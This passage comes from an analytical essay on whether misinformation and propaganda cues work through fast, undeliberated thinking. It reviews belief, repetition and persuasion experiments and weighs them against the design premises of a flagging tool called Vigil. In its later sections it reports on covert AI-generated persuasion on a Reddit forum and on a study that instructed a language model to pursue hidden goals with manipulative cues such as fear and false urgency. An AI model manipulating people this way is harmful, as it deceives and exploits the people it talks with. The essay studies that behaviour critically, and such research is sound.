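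The experiments were small, however. Each student in the Hopi experiment saw only two interrupted words labelled true and two labelled false, so the figures of 58 and 35 percent are each based on about 70 answers. The share of false words that students remembered as true rose from 21 to 33 percent, which was not quite statistically significant.

A third experiment used no interruption. Students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, and then saw true and false sentences about it. They judged whether some were true and only speed-read others. They judged false sentences correctly 83.1 percent of the time when they had not seen them before, but 75.5 percent of the time when they had speed-read them about ten seconds earlier. Speed-reading a true sentence first raised accuracy from 91.6 to 95.9 percent. Students who had already judged a false sentence did better on it the second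 time, so seeing it twice did not in itself lower accuracy.

In *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) tested whether such errors affect decisions. As Marsh and Yang (2017) describe, participants acted as judges and read reports of robberies that mixed true statements, shown in black, with false ones, shown in red. The false statements made one crime seem worse and the other milder. Half of the participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers while they read the false statements.

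According to Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays, readers who weren't given a distracting extra task recommended 7.03 years in prison when false statements made the crime sound worse and 6.03 years when they made it sound milder. The false statements influenced distracted readers more, and those readers remembered more of the statements as true. In another experiment, time pressure led people to use false information when they judged how much they liked a college student.

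### Guessing "true"

People who have forgotten whether a statement was labelled true or false may guess "true". According to the Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?*, Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder suspected that such guesses had distorted the evidence for Spinoza's view.

Some simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose people remember a label with probability *m*, whether it was "true" or "false", and otherwise guess "true" with probability *g*. Then:

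Correct answers for true items = *m* + (1 − *m*)*g*

Correct answers for false items = *m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *g*)

The two scores add up to 1 + *m*. For the smiles, the uninterrupted scores add up to 0.60 + 0.65 = 1.25, so *m* is 0.25. The interrupted scores add up to 0.65 + 0.35 = 1.00, so *m* is zero and *g* is 0.65. On this reading, the interruption wiped out memory for both labels equally, and the women then guessed "true" about two times in three. This explanation doesn't require them to have believed in a smile before rejecting it. Spinoza's view fits the same four scores, so we can't use them to decide between the two explanations.

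Gilbert and colleagues had considered whether guessing could explain the results of the Hopi experiment. When students saw words that had not come up before, they called 8 percent of them false and only 3 percent true, which suggests no general habit of guessing "true". If the students had been unsure about interrupted words, they might also have taken longer to answer, but they did not. Still, a sentence that people half remember may seem truer than one they have never seen. The students had a "no information" button for sentences that had come without a label, but no button for a label they had forgotten.

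Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, found that distraction led to more "true" answers when people had to choose between "true" and "false", but not when they could also answer "unsure".

Nadarevic and Erdfelder repeated the Hopi experiment with 86 students and used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. In the raw answers, distraction reduced correct "false" answers but not correct "true" ones, as Gilbert had found. After the model accounted for guessing, though, distraction impaired memory for "true" labels and had no detectable effect on memory for "false" ones. This is the opposite of what Spinoza's view predicts. In a similar experiment with trivia statements, distraction impaired memory for both labels. Distracted people guessed "true" more often in both experiments.

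Nadarevic and Erdfelder suggest that people store whichever labels are useful to them. Knowing that a twyrin is not a doctor is little help in learning Hopi, whereas a quiz contestant benefits from knowing which statements are false. The librarian here can use both colours of tag, as Descartes's does, but does not always use them.

### Checking claims against knowledge

Gilbert and colleagues used invented words and animals so that people would have to rely on the labels. But this also prevented people from checking the sentences against what they already knew, as readers often do. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, repeated the interruption experiment with statements about real things. Students had firm beliefs about some of them, such as "Soft soap is edible", and little idea about others, such as "Toothpaste contains sulfur".

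When students knew little about a false statement, interruption lowered their accuracy from 55 to 45 percent, much as Gilbert would expect. Accuracy fell only from 83 to 79 percent when false statements conflicted with firm beliefs. That drop was just short of statistical significance, so knowledge may have reduced the effect of interruption without removing it.

Richter and colleagues then tested whether people check statements even when they have no reason to. Students saw three-word sentences one word at a time and had to say whether a particular word was spelled correctly, so the meaning of the sentence was irrelevant. Yet when the last word was spelled correctly, students took 893 milliseconds on average to say so if the sentence was false, and 744 if it was true. They had apparently noticed that the sentence was false, and this slowed their "yes" answers. In a further experiment, where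 the words appeared faster, students who saw a true sentence also took longer to answer "no" to a misspelled last word (758 milliseconds) than "yes" to a correctly spelled one (697).

These results fit poorly with the idea that doubt is always slow and effortful. They show quick rejection but do not rule out an even briefer moment of acceptance before it. Richter and colleagues say they have not refuted Gilbert's model, which they think still applies when people know little about a subject, as when a layperson reads medical claims.

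Gilbert's pattern also depends on what a statement implies if it is false. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) found the pattern for descriptions such as "this person walks barefoot to work", which tell people little if they are false, but not for descriptions such as "this person is liberal". Someone who learns that the person is not liberal can remember that the person is conservative, instead of storing the original sentence with a "false" tag attached. Vorms and colleagues (2022) repeated the Hopi experiment with statements that varied in plausibility. Gilbert's pattern did not hold for the implausible ones, which people seemed to treat as false from the outset.

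Readers may also be able to adopt a sceptical attitude, despite the result with the smiling men. Richter and colleagues describe an experiment by Schul, Mayo and Burnstein (2004) in which people first saw a face they had learned to associate with either true or false messages. When the face suggested distrust, seeing a word such as "hollow" helped people respond to its opposite, such as "full", more than seeing a related word did. Distrust seems to have brought contrary ideas to mind within a fraction of a second. *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way*, a review of research on spontaneous disbelief, likewise concludes that people can reject false information without meaning to.

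A resident who parks on Mill Road every day may therefore notice at once if the shopkeeper's post gives the wrong number of spaces. The claim that "nobody wants" the bus lane may also seem wrong to her if her neighbour has been campaigning for it. But fast checking doesn't protect her from the invented survey of 1,200 shoppers, because she knows nothing that conflicts with it. Claims like this are the easiest for a manipulator to make up, and fast checking is least likely to catch them.

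### A truth bias without distraction

Truth bias is the tendency to believe information whether or not it is true. In Gilbert's view, distraction strengthens this bias by preventing people from disbelieving. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, asked whether people who can concentrate avoid it.

In their first experiment, 74 students in Brussels listened to two crime reports. A man and a woman took turns to read, and the students knew that one of them was reading only false statements, which came from unrelated reports. Half of the students were distracted by having to count every form of the French verb *avoir*. The false statements made one crime sound worse and the other milder, and they influenced how severely the students judged the offenders. Distraction made no significant difference to this influence. The gap in severity between the two reports was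 0.48 standard deviations for distracted students and 0.57 for the others. Both groups remembered more false statements as true than true ones as false.

A second experiment with 43 students followed the 1993 original more closely, using written reports and coloured text. The false statements again influenced both groups. But the distracted readers responded correctly on only 18 percent of the digit-task trials, so some may have neglected the task and concentrated on the reports. The task did make their memory worse overall, which suggests that it distracted them to some extent.

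People leaned towards "true" even when only half the statements were true. Pantazi and colleagues gave undistracted students equal numbers of true and false statements, and the students still gave the offender an average severity rating of 5.74 when the false statements made the crime sound worse and 4.69 when they made it sound milder.

Pantazi and colleagues conclude that this strong truth bias is evidence against Gilbert's view. If people believed everything at first and needed spare attention to disbelieve it, distraction should have increased the bias. They think it more likely that people understand that a statement is false when they hear it, and later remember the statement but forget that it was labelled false. They did not test this explanation directly, and experiments of this size could have missed a modest effect of distraction.

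The layout mattered more than distraction. In the last experiment by Pantazi and colleagues, 43 students read the statements one at a time, each with its label below it. Overall, they were no more likely to remember false statements as true than true statements as false. The researchers suggest that separate statements are easier to remember along with their labels, or that statements seem truer when they fit together in a story.

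A reader of the Mill Road post might therefore understand a flag on "death sentence", agree with it, and a week later remember only that an expert had called the bus lane a death sentence for the shops. Pausing over the flag might not prevent this. A tool might work better if it listed the post's claims one by one, or if it removed the phrase so that she has less to remember.

### Repetition and the illusory truth effect

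Familiarity can also affect belief when no label is involved, as the illusory truth effect shows. A common explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process and that people take this ease, or fluency, as a sign of truth. The effect could also explain the glark result, since a false sentence that students had just speed-read would have felt familiar when they judged it.

Kang and colleagues assume that repetition is a cue that works on the fast system. This seems right, because people feel that a statement is familiar without effort, whereas recalling relevant facts takes time. If so, repetition should influence people more when they are in a hurry, because they should rely more on familiarity and less on facts.

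Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021), in *Judging fast and slow*, expected this. In their first experiment, 70 students saw 80 trivia statements, such as one about how long a wombat takes to digest a meal. They later judged 80 statements, half of which they had already seen. Some had to answer within 650 milliseconds of the response options appearing, while the others had no time limit and were told to think carefully. The hurried students took 346 milliseconds on average, and the others took 2,327.

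Students judged 61 percent of the repeated statements true, compared with 51 percent of the new ones, and the gap was about the same in both groups. This first test had two weaknesses. Each statement appeared for three seconds before the clock started, so fast readers could have already made up their minds. The statements were also so obscure that more time may not have helped anyone recall useful facts.

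In the second experiment, 149 students heard the statements instead of reading them. The hurried group had one second to answer after each statement ended, and half of the statements were easy. Repetition raised the share of "true" answers from 52 to 57 percent, and time pressure again did not significantly change this effect. Repetition also influenced judgements of easy statements, though less than hard ones. The fast checking that Richter and colleagues found evidently does not give complete protection.

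In a third experiment, with 98 students, Nadarevic and colleagues made each hurried student answer faster than he or she had in 80 percent of earlier, unhurried trials. They also reworded the repeated statements so that students could not recognise them from the first few words. Time pressure still did not increase the effect.

An earlier experiment cited by Nadarevic and colleagues, which used instructions and a memory task instead of a deadline, had a different result. Repetition raised truth ratings by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale when people were motivated and had attention to spare, and by about 1.4 points when they lacked both. Most of the effect therefore remained even when people were in the best position to think.

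The referential theory (Unkelbach and Rom, 2017) explains why extra time might make little difference. On this theory, a statement activates related items in memory, and the more of these items are active and fit together, the truer the statement seems. Repetition and knowledge both strengthen the links between these items. Quick and slow judgements would then draw on the same network, and neither repetition nor knowledge would have to take effect before the other.

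*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* reports an experiment with 75 people and breaks their judgements down further, using a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to answer. In this analysis, repetition made people lean towards "true" before they began to judge. It also made evidence build up faster during the judgement and shortened the time spent on everything other than the decision.

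The claim that repetition targets the fast system is only partly right. Repetition can influence a judgement made in a third of a second, with little effort from the reader. But people who were told to think carefully, and took several times as long, were just as susceptible. Only telling readers to slow down when they see a repeated slogan would therefore probably not help much.

A more specific prompt might help. The title of Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues' (2025) *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* states that the effect is absent when people focus on accuracy. The glark experiment fits this, since students who judged a false sentence when they first saw it later did better on it. A tool could therefore ask readers whether a slogan is true when they first see it, before it becomes familiar.

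### Whether a tool could act before evaluation

Suppose Gilbert is right after all. In the glark experiment, students took 1.34 seconds on average to read a sentence and 1.90 seconds to read and judge one. Vigil's language models take at least 3.4 seconds to analyse a post. By the time a highlight appeared, an attentive reader would normally have understood the first sentence, believed it and begun to reconsider it. Even an instant highlight would be too late to prevent belief, because on Gilbert's view readers believe a sentence in the act of understanding it.

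If Richter and colleagues are right, readers with relevant knowledge start to check a sentence almost as soon as they have read it, so there is no useful gap for a tool here either. A tool can still act before the person reads a post, as Vigil's auto-analyze mode does when it obscures the post until the analysis is done. The tool could then rewrite the post or give the reader a question to keep in mind. Both could work whether or not belief comes first.

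Gilbert's view also gives no reason to deal with rhetoric before facts. It applies to every statement people understand, so a reader would believe "40 parking spaces gone" just as automatically as anything with "butcher" in it. The labels in his experiments marked which statements were false, so they are more like fact-checks than flags on loaded language. If people do believe first and doubt later, knowing which claims are false is at least as urgent as knowing which words are manipulative.

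A defender of the premise can reply that the word "butcher" arouses anger, and that the anger might come before any judgement of truth. These experiments don't rule that out, because they measured whether people took statements to be true, not what people felt on reading them. But the designers would then need evidence about emotional wording itself, which research on belief doesn't provide.

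## Do rhetorical cues persuade more when people cannot deliberate?

Vigil's designers are committed to fast-system targeting, the claim that a rhetorical cue persuades by engaging fast processing. For example, the word "butcher" may make a reader angry at the council before she has judged anything in the shopkeeper's post. If this is right, a cue should persuade people more when something keeps them from deliberating. To test this, experimenters have to vary both the wording and the reader's chance to deliberate. Showing that the cue persuades is not enough, because a sound argument also persuades.

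### The interaction test

Imagine four groups of people reading about the Mill Road bus lane. Two groups read that "a leading transport expert" expects the shops to suffer, and the other two read the same forecast without a source. One group of each kind has to remember a pattern of dots while reading. Everyone then rates their opposition to the bus lane from 0 to 100, with these invented averages:

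| | No expert | Expert | Effect of the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to deliberate | 50 | 54 | 4 |
| Under load | 52 | 64 | 12 |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

(64 − 52) − (54 − 50) = 12 − 4 = 8

A positive interaction, in which the expert persuades people more when they cannot deliberate, supports the idea that such cues target the fast system. A negative interaction would mean that she mainly persuades people who have attention to spare, presumably because of something they think about her.

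The experiment needs all four groups to distinguish whether load makes people defer more to the expert or just makes everyone more hostile to the bus lane. Among people who read about the expert, opposition rose from 54 to 64 under load, which fits either explanation. If people under load who read about no expert had averaged 60 instead of 52, the expert would have added 4 points with or without load, and the interaction would have been zero.

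Interactions are also hard to detect. If the ratings have a standard deviation of σ and each group has *n* people, the standard error of the expert's effect in one row is σ√(2/*n*). The interaction is the difference between two such effects, so its standard error is 2σ/√*n*. With σ = 25 and *n* = 100, that is 5 points, and the experiment would miss a true interaction of 8 points more often than not. An 80 percent chance of detecting it would require about 306 people per group, or more than 1,200 in all. Many of the relevant experiments had fewer than 200 people. They could reliably detect only very large interactions, so failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

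Researchers have limited deliberation either by reducing people's ability to think, with a memory task or a deadline, or by reducing their motivation, with an issue that doesn't affect them. An indifferent reader could still think about a post if a tool's flag gave her a reason to, but a reader with no attention to spare may not be able to use the flag.

### Experts, celebrities and likable speakers

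Most of the evidence on expert sources comes from experiments that varied motivation. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman played 145 students at the University of Missouri recordings of a speaker arguing for a comprehensive exam, the same proposal that Kruglanski and Thompson later used with David Whittaker's résumé. Half of the students read that policy changes would come the following year, and the other half read that the changes would come in ten years.

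The speech supposedly drew on a report by either a local high school class or the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor. The strong version of its eight arguments offered statistics, for example that the exam had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinions and anecdotes, such as a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

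Averaging the published group means gives roughly these effects on a standardized scale:

| | Advantage of the expert source | Advantage of strong arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Changes next year | 0.12 | 1.11 |
| Changes in ten years | 0.71 | 0.34 |

The expert source had a larger effect on students whom the exam would not affect, because the changes were ten years off, than on the other students (0.71 versus 0.12). The difference of 0.59 only just reached statistical significance. Both groups remembered equally many of the arguments, so the unaffected students had apparently listened to the speech without being influenced much by the quality of its arguments. This partly answers the objection from proponents of the unimodel that indifferent people take in a short cue and miss the long arguments after it.

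Petty and colleagues also surveyed 18 students who had heard no speech. Only students who had a stake and heard strong arguments were reliably more favourable to the exam than this group. Students without a stake averaged about 0.5 above the no-speech group if they heard from the expert source, and about 0.2 below it if they heard from the high-school class. Part of the expert's advantage may therefore have come from students dismissing a report by schoolchildren. The comparison is rough because the no-speech group was small and answered about two years after the others.

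Other studies found a similar pattern for likable or famous speakers. In a second experiment by Chaiken, students without a stake changed their opinions more after one argument from a likable speaker than after five from an unlikable one, while students with a stake leaned slightly the other way. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found that sports celebrities in a magazine advertisement had more influence than ordinary citizens on people who were less involved with the product. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects by Carpenter broadly confirmed the model's central prediction, so the evidence extends beyond a few old experiments with students.

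The results differ when researchers limit attention. In Kruglanski and Thompson's second résumé experiment, Whittaker's expertise raised support for the exam by 1.45 points among students who could concentrate but lowered it by 0.74 among distracted students. The interaction is −2.19, whereas fast-system targeting predicts a positive one. In their third experiment, distraction did not weaken the effect of the two-sentence summary, but this supports fast-system targeting less than a stronger effect under distraction would.

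Thinking about a message can also make people more likely to be swayed by an expert, as in Chaiken and Maheswaran's 1994 experiment with an ambiguous message. An indifferent reader might defer to the phrase "a leading transport expert" because it is short and easy to take in. A careful reader might also be swayed if she interprets the mixed evidence about parking in the expert's favour, and asking her to deliberate would not obviously help.

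### Hearing the same message again

The illusory truth effect concerns single statements, and time pressure does little to change it. A campaign may also repeat a whole message, including its arguments, and familiarity could affect how people read it the next time. Garcia-Marques and Mackie (2001), in *The Feeling of Familiarity as a Regulator of Persuasive Processing*, tested this with a message against government controls on the industries that cause acid rain. Most students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, favoured such controls.

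In the first experiment, 120 students heard a strong or weak version of the message up to four times, or not at all. Each time they rated something superficial, such as the pitch of the voice or the sound quality, so they had little reason to think about the arguments. Then everyone read the message on a screen and gave an opinion. Students who were new to the message found the strong version more persuasive than the weak one, but those who had heard it even once did not. The evidence for this difference was thin because it was significant only on a one-sided test.

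The second experiment, with 203 students, used a subtler form of repetition. Some students heard the acid rain message as background noise while they concentrated on a text about weight-loss centres. Everyone then read the message. The table shows how much they agreed with it on a scale from 0 to 10, adjusted for their earlier opinions.

| | Weak arguments | Strong arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
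| Message new | 3.57 | 4.51 | 0.94 |
| Message familiar | 4.45 | 4.47 | 0.02 |

Familiarity made the weak message as persuasive as the strong one but did not make the strong one more persuasive. If this holds outside the laboratory, repeating a message helps most when its arguments are weak.

Tiredness is an unlikely explanation. In the first experiment, one extra hearing of about a minute was enough to produce the effect. In the second, students who heard the background message still distinguished strong from weak arguments about weight-loss centres. Familiarity did not make readers skip the text either. Reading times did not differ reliably between the groups in the first experiment, and in the second, students who knew the message took about 9 percent less time.

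These experiments suggest that repetition makes people less inclined to deliberate even when they are able to. They don't show that repetition persuades people more when they can't deliberate, because nobody had a memory task while forming an opinion about acid rain. A forced pause might do little to make people deliberate, since students spent about a minute on the familiar text without one. A question about a particular argument seems more promising, because readers can't answer it just from a sense that the text is familiar.

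### Slippery slopes

A slippery slope argument claims that a small step will lead by stages to a disaster. For example, if Dan spends an extra $5 today, he will spend an extra $20 tomorrow and soon be broke. *And the Next Thing You Know* (Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch, 2025) reports 15 studies of how people judge such arguments. It mainly examines why conservatives find them more logical than liberals do, a difference that appeared in the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile. One correlational study and one experiment address deliberation.

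In the correlational study, 404 people rated 12 slippery slope arguments. They also took a test similar to Frederick's, in which the questions have tempting but wrong answers, and rated how much they enjoy reasoning and how much they trust their hunches. Anderson and colleagues combined the test results and these two self-ratings into one score for intuitive thinking. They then used a mediation analysis to split the link between politics and the argument ratings into a part that runs through intuitive thinking and a part that does not. The total link was 0.36, of which 0.10, a little over a quarter, ran through intuitive thinking.

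That division assumes that politics affects thinking style, which in turn affects how people judge the arguments. The same numbers could arise if something else, such as education, influenced all three. Even a correct mediation analysis would describe people's habits without showing what happens when a given reader stops to think.

The experiment comes closer to answering the question. Anderson and colleagues asked half of 501 participants to think deliberately, had them tick a box to confirm that they would, and hid the rating scale for the first 10 seconds of each argument. This group rated the arguments 4.00 out of 9 for logic, compared with 4.49 in the other group, a modest but clear difference of 0.30 standard deviations. The effect seems larger for conservatives, whose ratings fell from 4.97 to 4.00, than for liberals, whose ratings fell by 0.21. But the test of whether politics changed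 the effect was not significant, so the contrast could be due to chance.

Even this experiment has only half of the design that the interaction test requires, because every argument in it was a slippery slope. People who have just promised to think hard may mark down any argument, not just slippery slopes. The researchers could have tested this by adding statements from another of their studies that jump straight from the $5 to the ruin. If deliberation lowered those ratings by half a point too, the slippery structure would not explain the drop.

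The study that used these shorter statements also suggests that slippery slope arguments don't work by intuition alone. People found the arguments more logical with the middle step than without it. They were following the sequence at least loosely, and a plausible step made the conclusion seem to follow. But participants rated how logical the arguments were, and a reader can find an argument against a bus lane silly and still worry about what the lane will lead to.

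Evidence from personality scales has a similar limit. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that a willingness to think carefully protects people better than knowledge of the subject does. People with more experience of a domain answered its questions more accurately, but were no better at resisting a persuader. However, the persuader used fluent, information-dense counterarguments. People willing to think carefully may have resisted because they could find flaws in those arguments, which doesn't show how they would react to a word like "spineless".

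### Emotional wording and emotional faces

Loaded language is by far the most common technique in the propaganda data that Vigil builds on, so the designers' case depends heavily on emotion. Some research seems to support that case. In *Reliance on Emotion Promotes Belief in Fake News*, Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020) found that people asked to rely on their emotions when judging news items believed false items more than others did. Brady, Gantman and Van Bavel (2020) found that moral and emotional words capture attention more readily than neutral words, and linked this to retweets of political messages.

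Neither result shows whether the effect of emotional wording depends on how much people deliberate. Martel and colleagues varied how people approached the news, but not its wording. Brady and colleagues measured attention and sharing, but someone who notices the word "butcher" may then think about it more than about the rest of the post.

Van Kleef, van den Berg and Heerdink (2015), in *The Persuasive Power of Emotions*, ran the full test, though with facial expressions instead of words. Their 130 participants first read an article about a proposal to make kite surfing an Olympic sport. Half of them then had to memorize a ten-digit phone number and keep rehearsing it. Afterward, everyone had two minutes to read an interview in which a sports journalist repeated much the same facts, beside a photograph of him looking either happy or sad. Because the facts first came before the phone number,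 the mental load of rehearsing it could not stop people from initially learning about the sport.

The table shows how positively they then rated kite surfing, on a scale up to 100.

| | Sad face | Happy face | Effect of the happy face |
|---|---|---|---|
| No phone number | 63.13 | 77.12 | 13.99 |
| Phone number | 69.85 | 72.32 | 2.47 |

The journalist's expression had a large effect on people who could concentrate (13.99) and no detectable effect on people who could not (2.47), so the interaction is 2.47 − 13.99 = −11.52. A separate scale for negative ratings showed the same pattern, but its interaction was not statistically significant.

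Van Kleef and colleagues had predicted this, because on their theory people treat someone else's emotion as information and work out what it implies. Their first experiment, which supports the theory, told 43 students about plans to drop bobsleighing from the Olympics and how another person felt about it. Van Kleef and colleagues predicted that students would like bobsleighing more if the person was sad about the plans than if the person was happy, since someone who is sad to see a sport go must think well of it. The results matched the prediction. If emotions simply spread from person to person, the happy reaction should have made students like everything more, including bobsleighing. Inferring what the person thinks of the sport takes a step of reasoning, which may be why remembering a phone number interfered.

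A weakness of the kite surfing result is that people rehearsing a phone number may not look at the photograph. A separate study confirmed that the two faces looked happy and sad, but people have to notice an expression before it can affect them through either fast or slow thinking. The size of the interaction is also uncertain because each group had about 32 people.

The Mill Road post differs from these faces in another way. The shopkeeper's wording *expresses* his anger, and a reader may infer that the plan is bad if it has upset him so much. It may also *arouse* her own anger, which could bias her without any inference. Van Kleef and colleagues studied the first kind of influence. They note that researchers who study the second usually treat emotion as a peripheral cue, and that some of their models predict less influence as people think more. Both accounts can be true, and the same word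 could influence a reader in both ways. These results don't justify treating emotional language in general as aimed at the fast system.

### Popularity, urgency and the status quo

Bandwagon appeals seem suited to people who don't want to think, because a claim's popularity is easy to take in. *Following the herd* (2025), a study of online shoppers, points out that much of the earlier research varied such cues and looked at the outcome without directly measuring which heuristic people had used. Someone who buys a kettle with 4,000 reviews may be following the crowd, or she may have reasoned that a faulty kettle would have attracted complaints by now.

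Some cues may not persuade people. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) compared paragraphs with and without appeals to urgency, authority and social proof (evidence that other people approve). Average trust was 3.90 with the cues and 3.97 without them. The participants were highly educated and technically literate, and may have recognized the wording as promotional. They could also deliberate freely, so the result doesn't show whether the same cues would persuade them when they were tired or distracted.

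Mental load can have little effect on a bias. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) reports a chatbot experiment on status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an option because it is the current one. A complex conversation before the choice raised people's ratings of mental demand from 1.97 to 3.28. In a budget task, the bias was strong without this load and only slightly stronger with it. In an investment task, neither the status quo nor the load made a difference. The experiment tested default options rather than rhetoric, but Vigil's designers expect rhetorical cues to work through similar biases.

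### One cue in several roles

These mixed results fit Petty's view that the same feature of a message can have different effects depending on how much people are thinking. In a 1981 experiment that Petty and colleagues describe, for example, rhetorical questions made students think more about a message when the issue did not affect them, but disrupted their thinking when it did. "Do we really want Mill Road to die?" might therefore prompt more thought in readers the issue does not affect and distract those it does.

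As in the dispute over the résumé experiments, this flexibility makes the theory easy to defend after the fact, because it can explain a positive, negative or zero interaction. Simply Psychology lists this among the standard criticisms of the elaboration likelihood model.

Researchers can avoid the problem by deciding in advance which role they expect and adding a condition that would reveal it. For the expert on Mill Road, the predictions might look like this:

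| What the expert's title does | Who should respond most | A further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Serves as a simple cue | People thinking little | A professor of marine biology works nearly as well |
| Counts as evidence about the plan | People thinking hard | A professor of marine biology does not work |
| Biases the reader's thoughts | People thinking hard | The title matters for mixed arguments more than for clearly strong or weak ones |
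| Changes how much people think | People with no strong reason to think or not to think | The gap between strong and weak arguments grows or shrinks |

The model also makes a central prediction that results could contradict, which is that the quality of arguments matters more to people who are motivated and able to think. If that prediction had failed across the 134 effects in Carpenter's analysis, the idea of multiple roles could not have explained the failure.

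Vigil's designers attach one bias to each technique and treat the technique as aimed at the fast system wherever it appears. The kite surfing and résumé experiments are compatible with Petty's model, but they count against a rule that expert names and shows of emotion always work on the fast system. The designers could adopt Petty's view instead, but they would then have to accept that wording alone does not reveal how it will affect a particular reader. A highlight based on wording could at most mark something that *might* act as a shortcut.

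### Counting cues in a text

Counting cues in a text is much easier than running experiments on readers, and language models have made it easier still. The counts can look like evidence that a writer exploits fast thinking.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses AI-generated comments from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Researchers at the University of Zurich posted the comments between November 2024 and March 2025 without telling the other users. Some comments included claims of personal trauma or professional experience, and the researchers tailored some replies to users' inferred age, gender and politics. Reddit banned the researchers' accounts after the forum's moderators made the experiment public, and the moderators released the comments.

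A language model then coded 1,532 of these comments for eight biases from Kahneman's book. It found that 43.8 percent showed the availability heuristic, which here means treating a vivid case as a sign of how common something is. It found that 40.5 percent showed representativeness, or judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype. Confirmation bias came fifth, at 24.4 percent, although Jaidka and Ahmed single it out as especially prevalent.

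Two people judged a sample of 400 labels, and they agreed closely with each other and with the model. This agreement shows only that the labels are consistent. Under the coding rules, a comment exhibits a bias when its *author* reasons badly, for instance by generalizing from one anecdote. The labels don't show whether a reader makes the same mistake. A reader might notice that one anecdote proves nothing, or might accept it even after thinking about it for some time.

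Nearly three quarters of the comments appealed to an external authority, but this category includes references to laws and research reports. A comment that cites a relevant study to someone who wants to examine it counts the same as one that drops a famous name. The accounts did change some minds, since users awarded them "deltas", the forum's mark for a changed opinion. Jaidka and Ahmed did not test which comments earned deltas, and a delta would not show how much the user had deliberated.

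Anderson and colleagues had ChatGPT score more than 57,000 comments from political forums on Reddit for slippery slope thinking, on a scale from 0 to 2. Each extra point was associated with 2.81 more upvotes, after controlling for the forum's politics and comment length. But an upvote mostly shows approval, often from people who already agreed, and ChatGPT's scores matched those of human coders only moderately well.

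### What happened when a model used more cues

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both the cues and their apparent effects. A Google DeepMind team ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion about a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Most then discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while the others read cards that argued for one side. Afterwards everyone gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition.

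Akbulut and colleagues always gave the model a hidden goal. For some participants, they also instructed it to use specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. For others, they left out that instruction and told the model not to deceive. In the policy studies, a second language model found at least one of eight manipulative cues in 30.3 percent of replies under the first instructions and 8.8 percent under the second. Both versions changed more opinions than the cards did, but on policy the researchers found no significant difference between the two, even though the first used manipulative cues far more often.

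In the investment studies, the instruction to manipulate made the model better at strengthening opinions that people already leaned towards, and in the health studies it made the model better at reversing opinions. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so they can't say whether cues caused these effects. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, since one ruled out deception.

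Individual cues had mixed associations with the outcomes. People were more likely to change their beliefs in the model's favour when it made them doubt their surroundings or maligned another group, and less likely to when it appealed to fear or guilt. Those appeals may have backfired, but the model may also have turned to fear because a participant was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons. Eight cues and four outcomes make up to 32 pairs, of which one or two would appear significant by chance.

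These results cast some doubt on a tool that scores a text by how many cues it contains. They neither support nor refute the idea that cues target the fast system, because none of the studies put participants under cognitive load. A cue that fails on average because people have time to see through it could still persuade hurried readers, or it may fail with everyone. To find out which, the team would have to repeat the policy study with half of the participants doing a memory task at the same time.

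### Where each cue stands

Kang and colleagues describe no experiment that varies both a cue and people's chance to deliberate for any of the techniques on Vigil's list. Such experiments may well exist for some of them, as fear appeals, for example, have a large research literature. Loaded language would be the most useful to test first because it accounts for so many of the highlights a reader would see. The experiment would need only two wordings of the same post, a memory task and somewhat more than a thousand readers.

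| Cue | On Vigil's list? | Test | Does it persuade more when people deliberate less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert source, short mention | Yes | Low stake in the issue (Petty and colleagues); distraction (Kruglanski and Thompson) | Yes with low motivation; distraction did not weaken it |
| Expert source, long résumé | Yes | Distraction (Kruglanski and Thompson) | No, less |
| Likable or famous source | No | Low involvement (Chaiken; Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann) | Yes with low motivation |
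| Repeated statement | Yes | Time pressure (Nadarevic and colleagues) | No clear difference |
| Repeated message | Yes | No limit on deliberation (Garcia-Marques and Mackie) | Unknown; repetition itself seems to reduce scrutiny |
| Slippery slope | No | Instructions and a delay (Anderson and colleagues) | Perhaps; the study had no other arguments for comparison |
| Another person's emotional expression | Not as such | Memory task (Van Kleef and colleagues) | No, less |
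| Bandwagon | Yes | No limit on deliberation (*The Transparency Trap*) | Unknown; no effect on trust overall |
| Appeal to fear, name calling, doubt | Yes | Correlations only, for similar cues (Akbulut and colleagues) | Unknown |
| Loaded language, exaggeration or minimization, flag-waving, causal oversimplification, slogans, black-and-white fallacy, thought-terminating clichés, whataboutism, straw man, red herring, reductio ad Hitlerum | Yes | None described by Vigil's designers | Unknown |

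## Does deliberation help people tell true from false?

Researchers have seldom tested whether deliberation weakens the effect of a particular rhetorical cue, but they have often tested whether it helps people tell true news from false. Their experiments bear on the third premise behind Vigil, that readers correct the error once they deliberate. If that premise holds, a tool that gets people to think could be useful even if its designers are wrong about how rhetoric works.

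### Discernment and response bias

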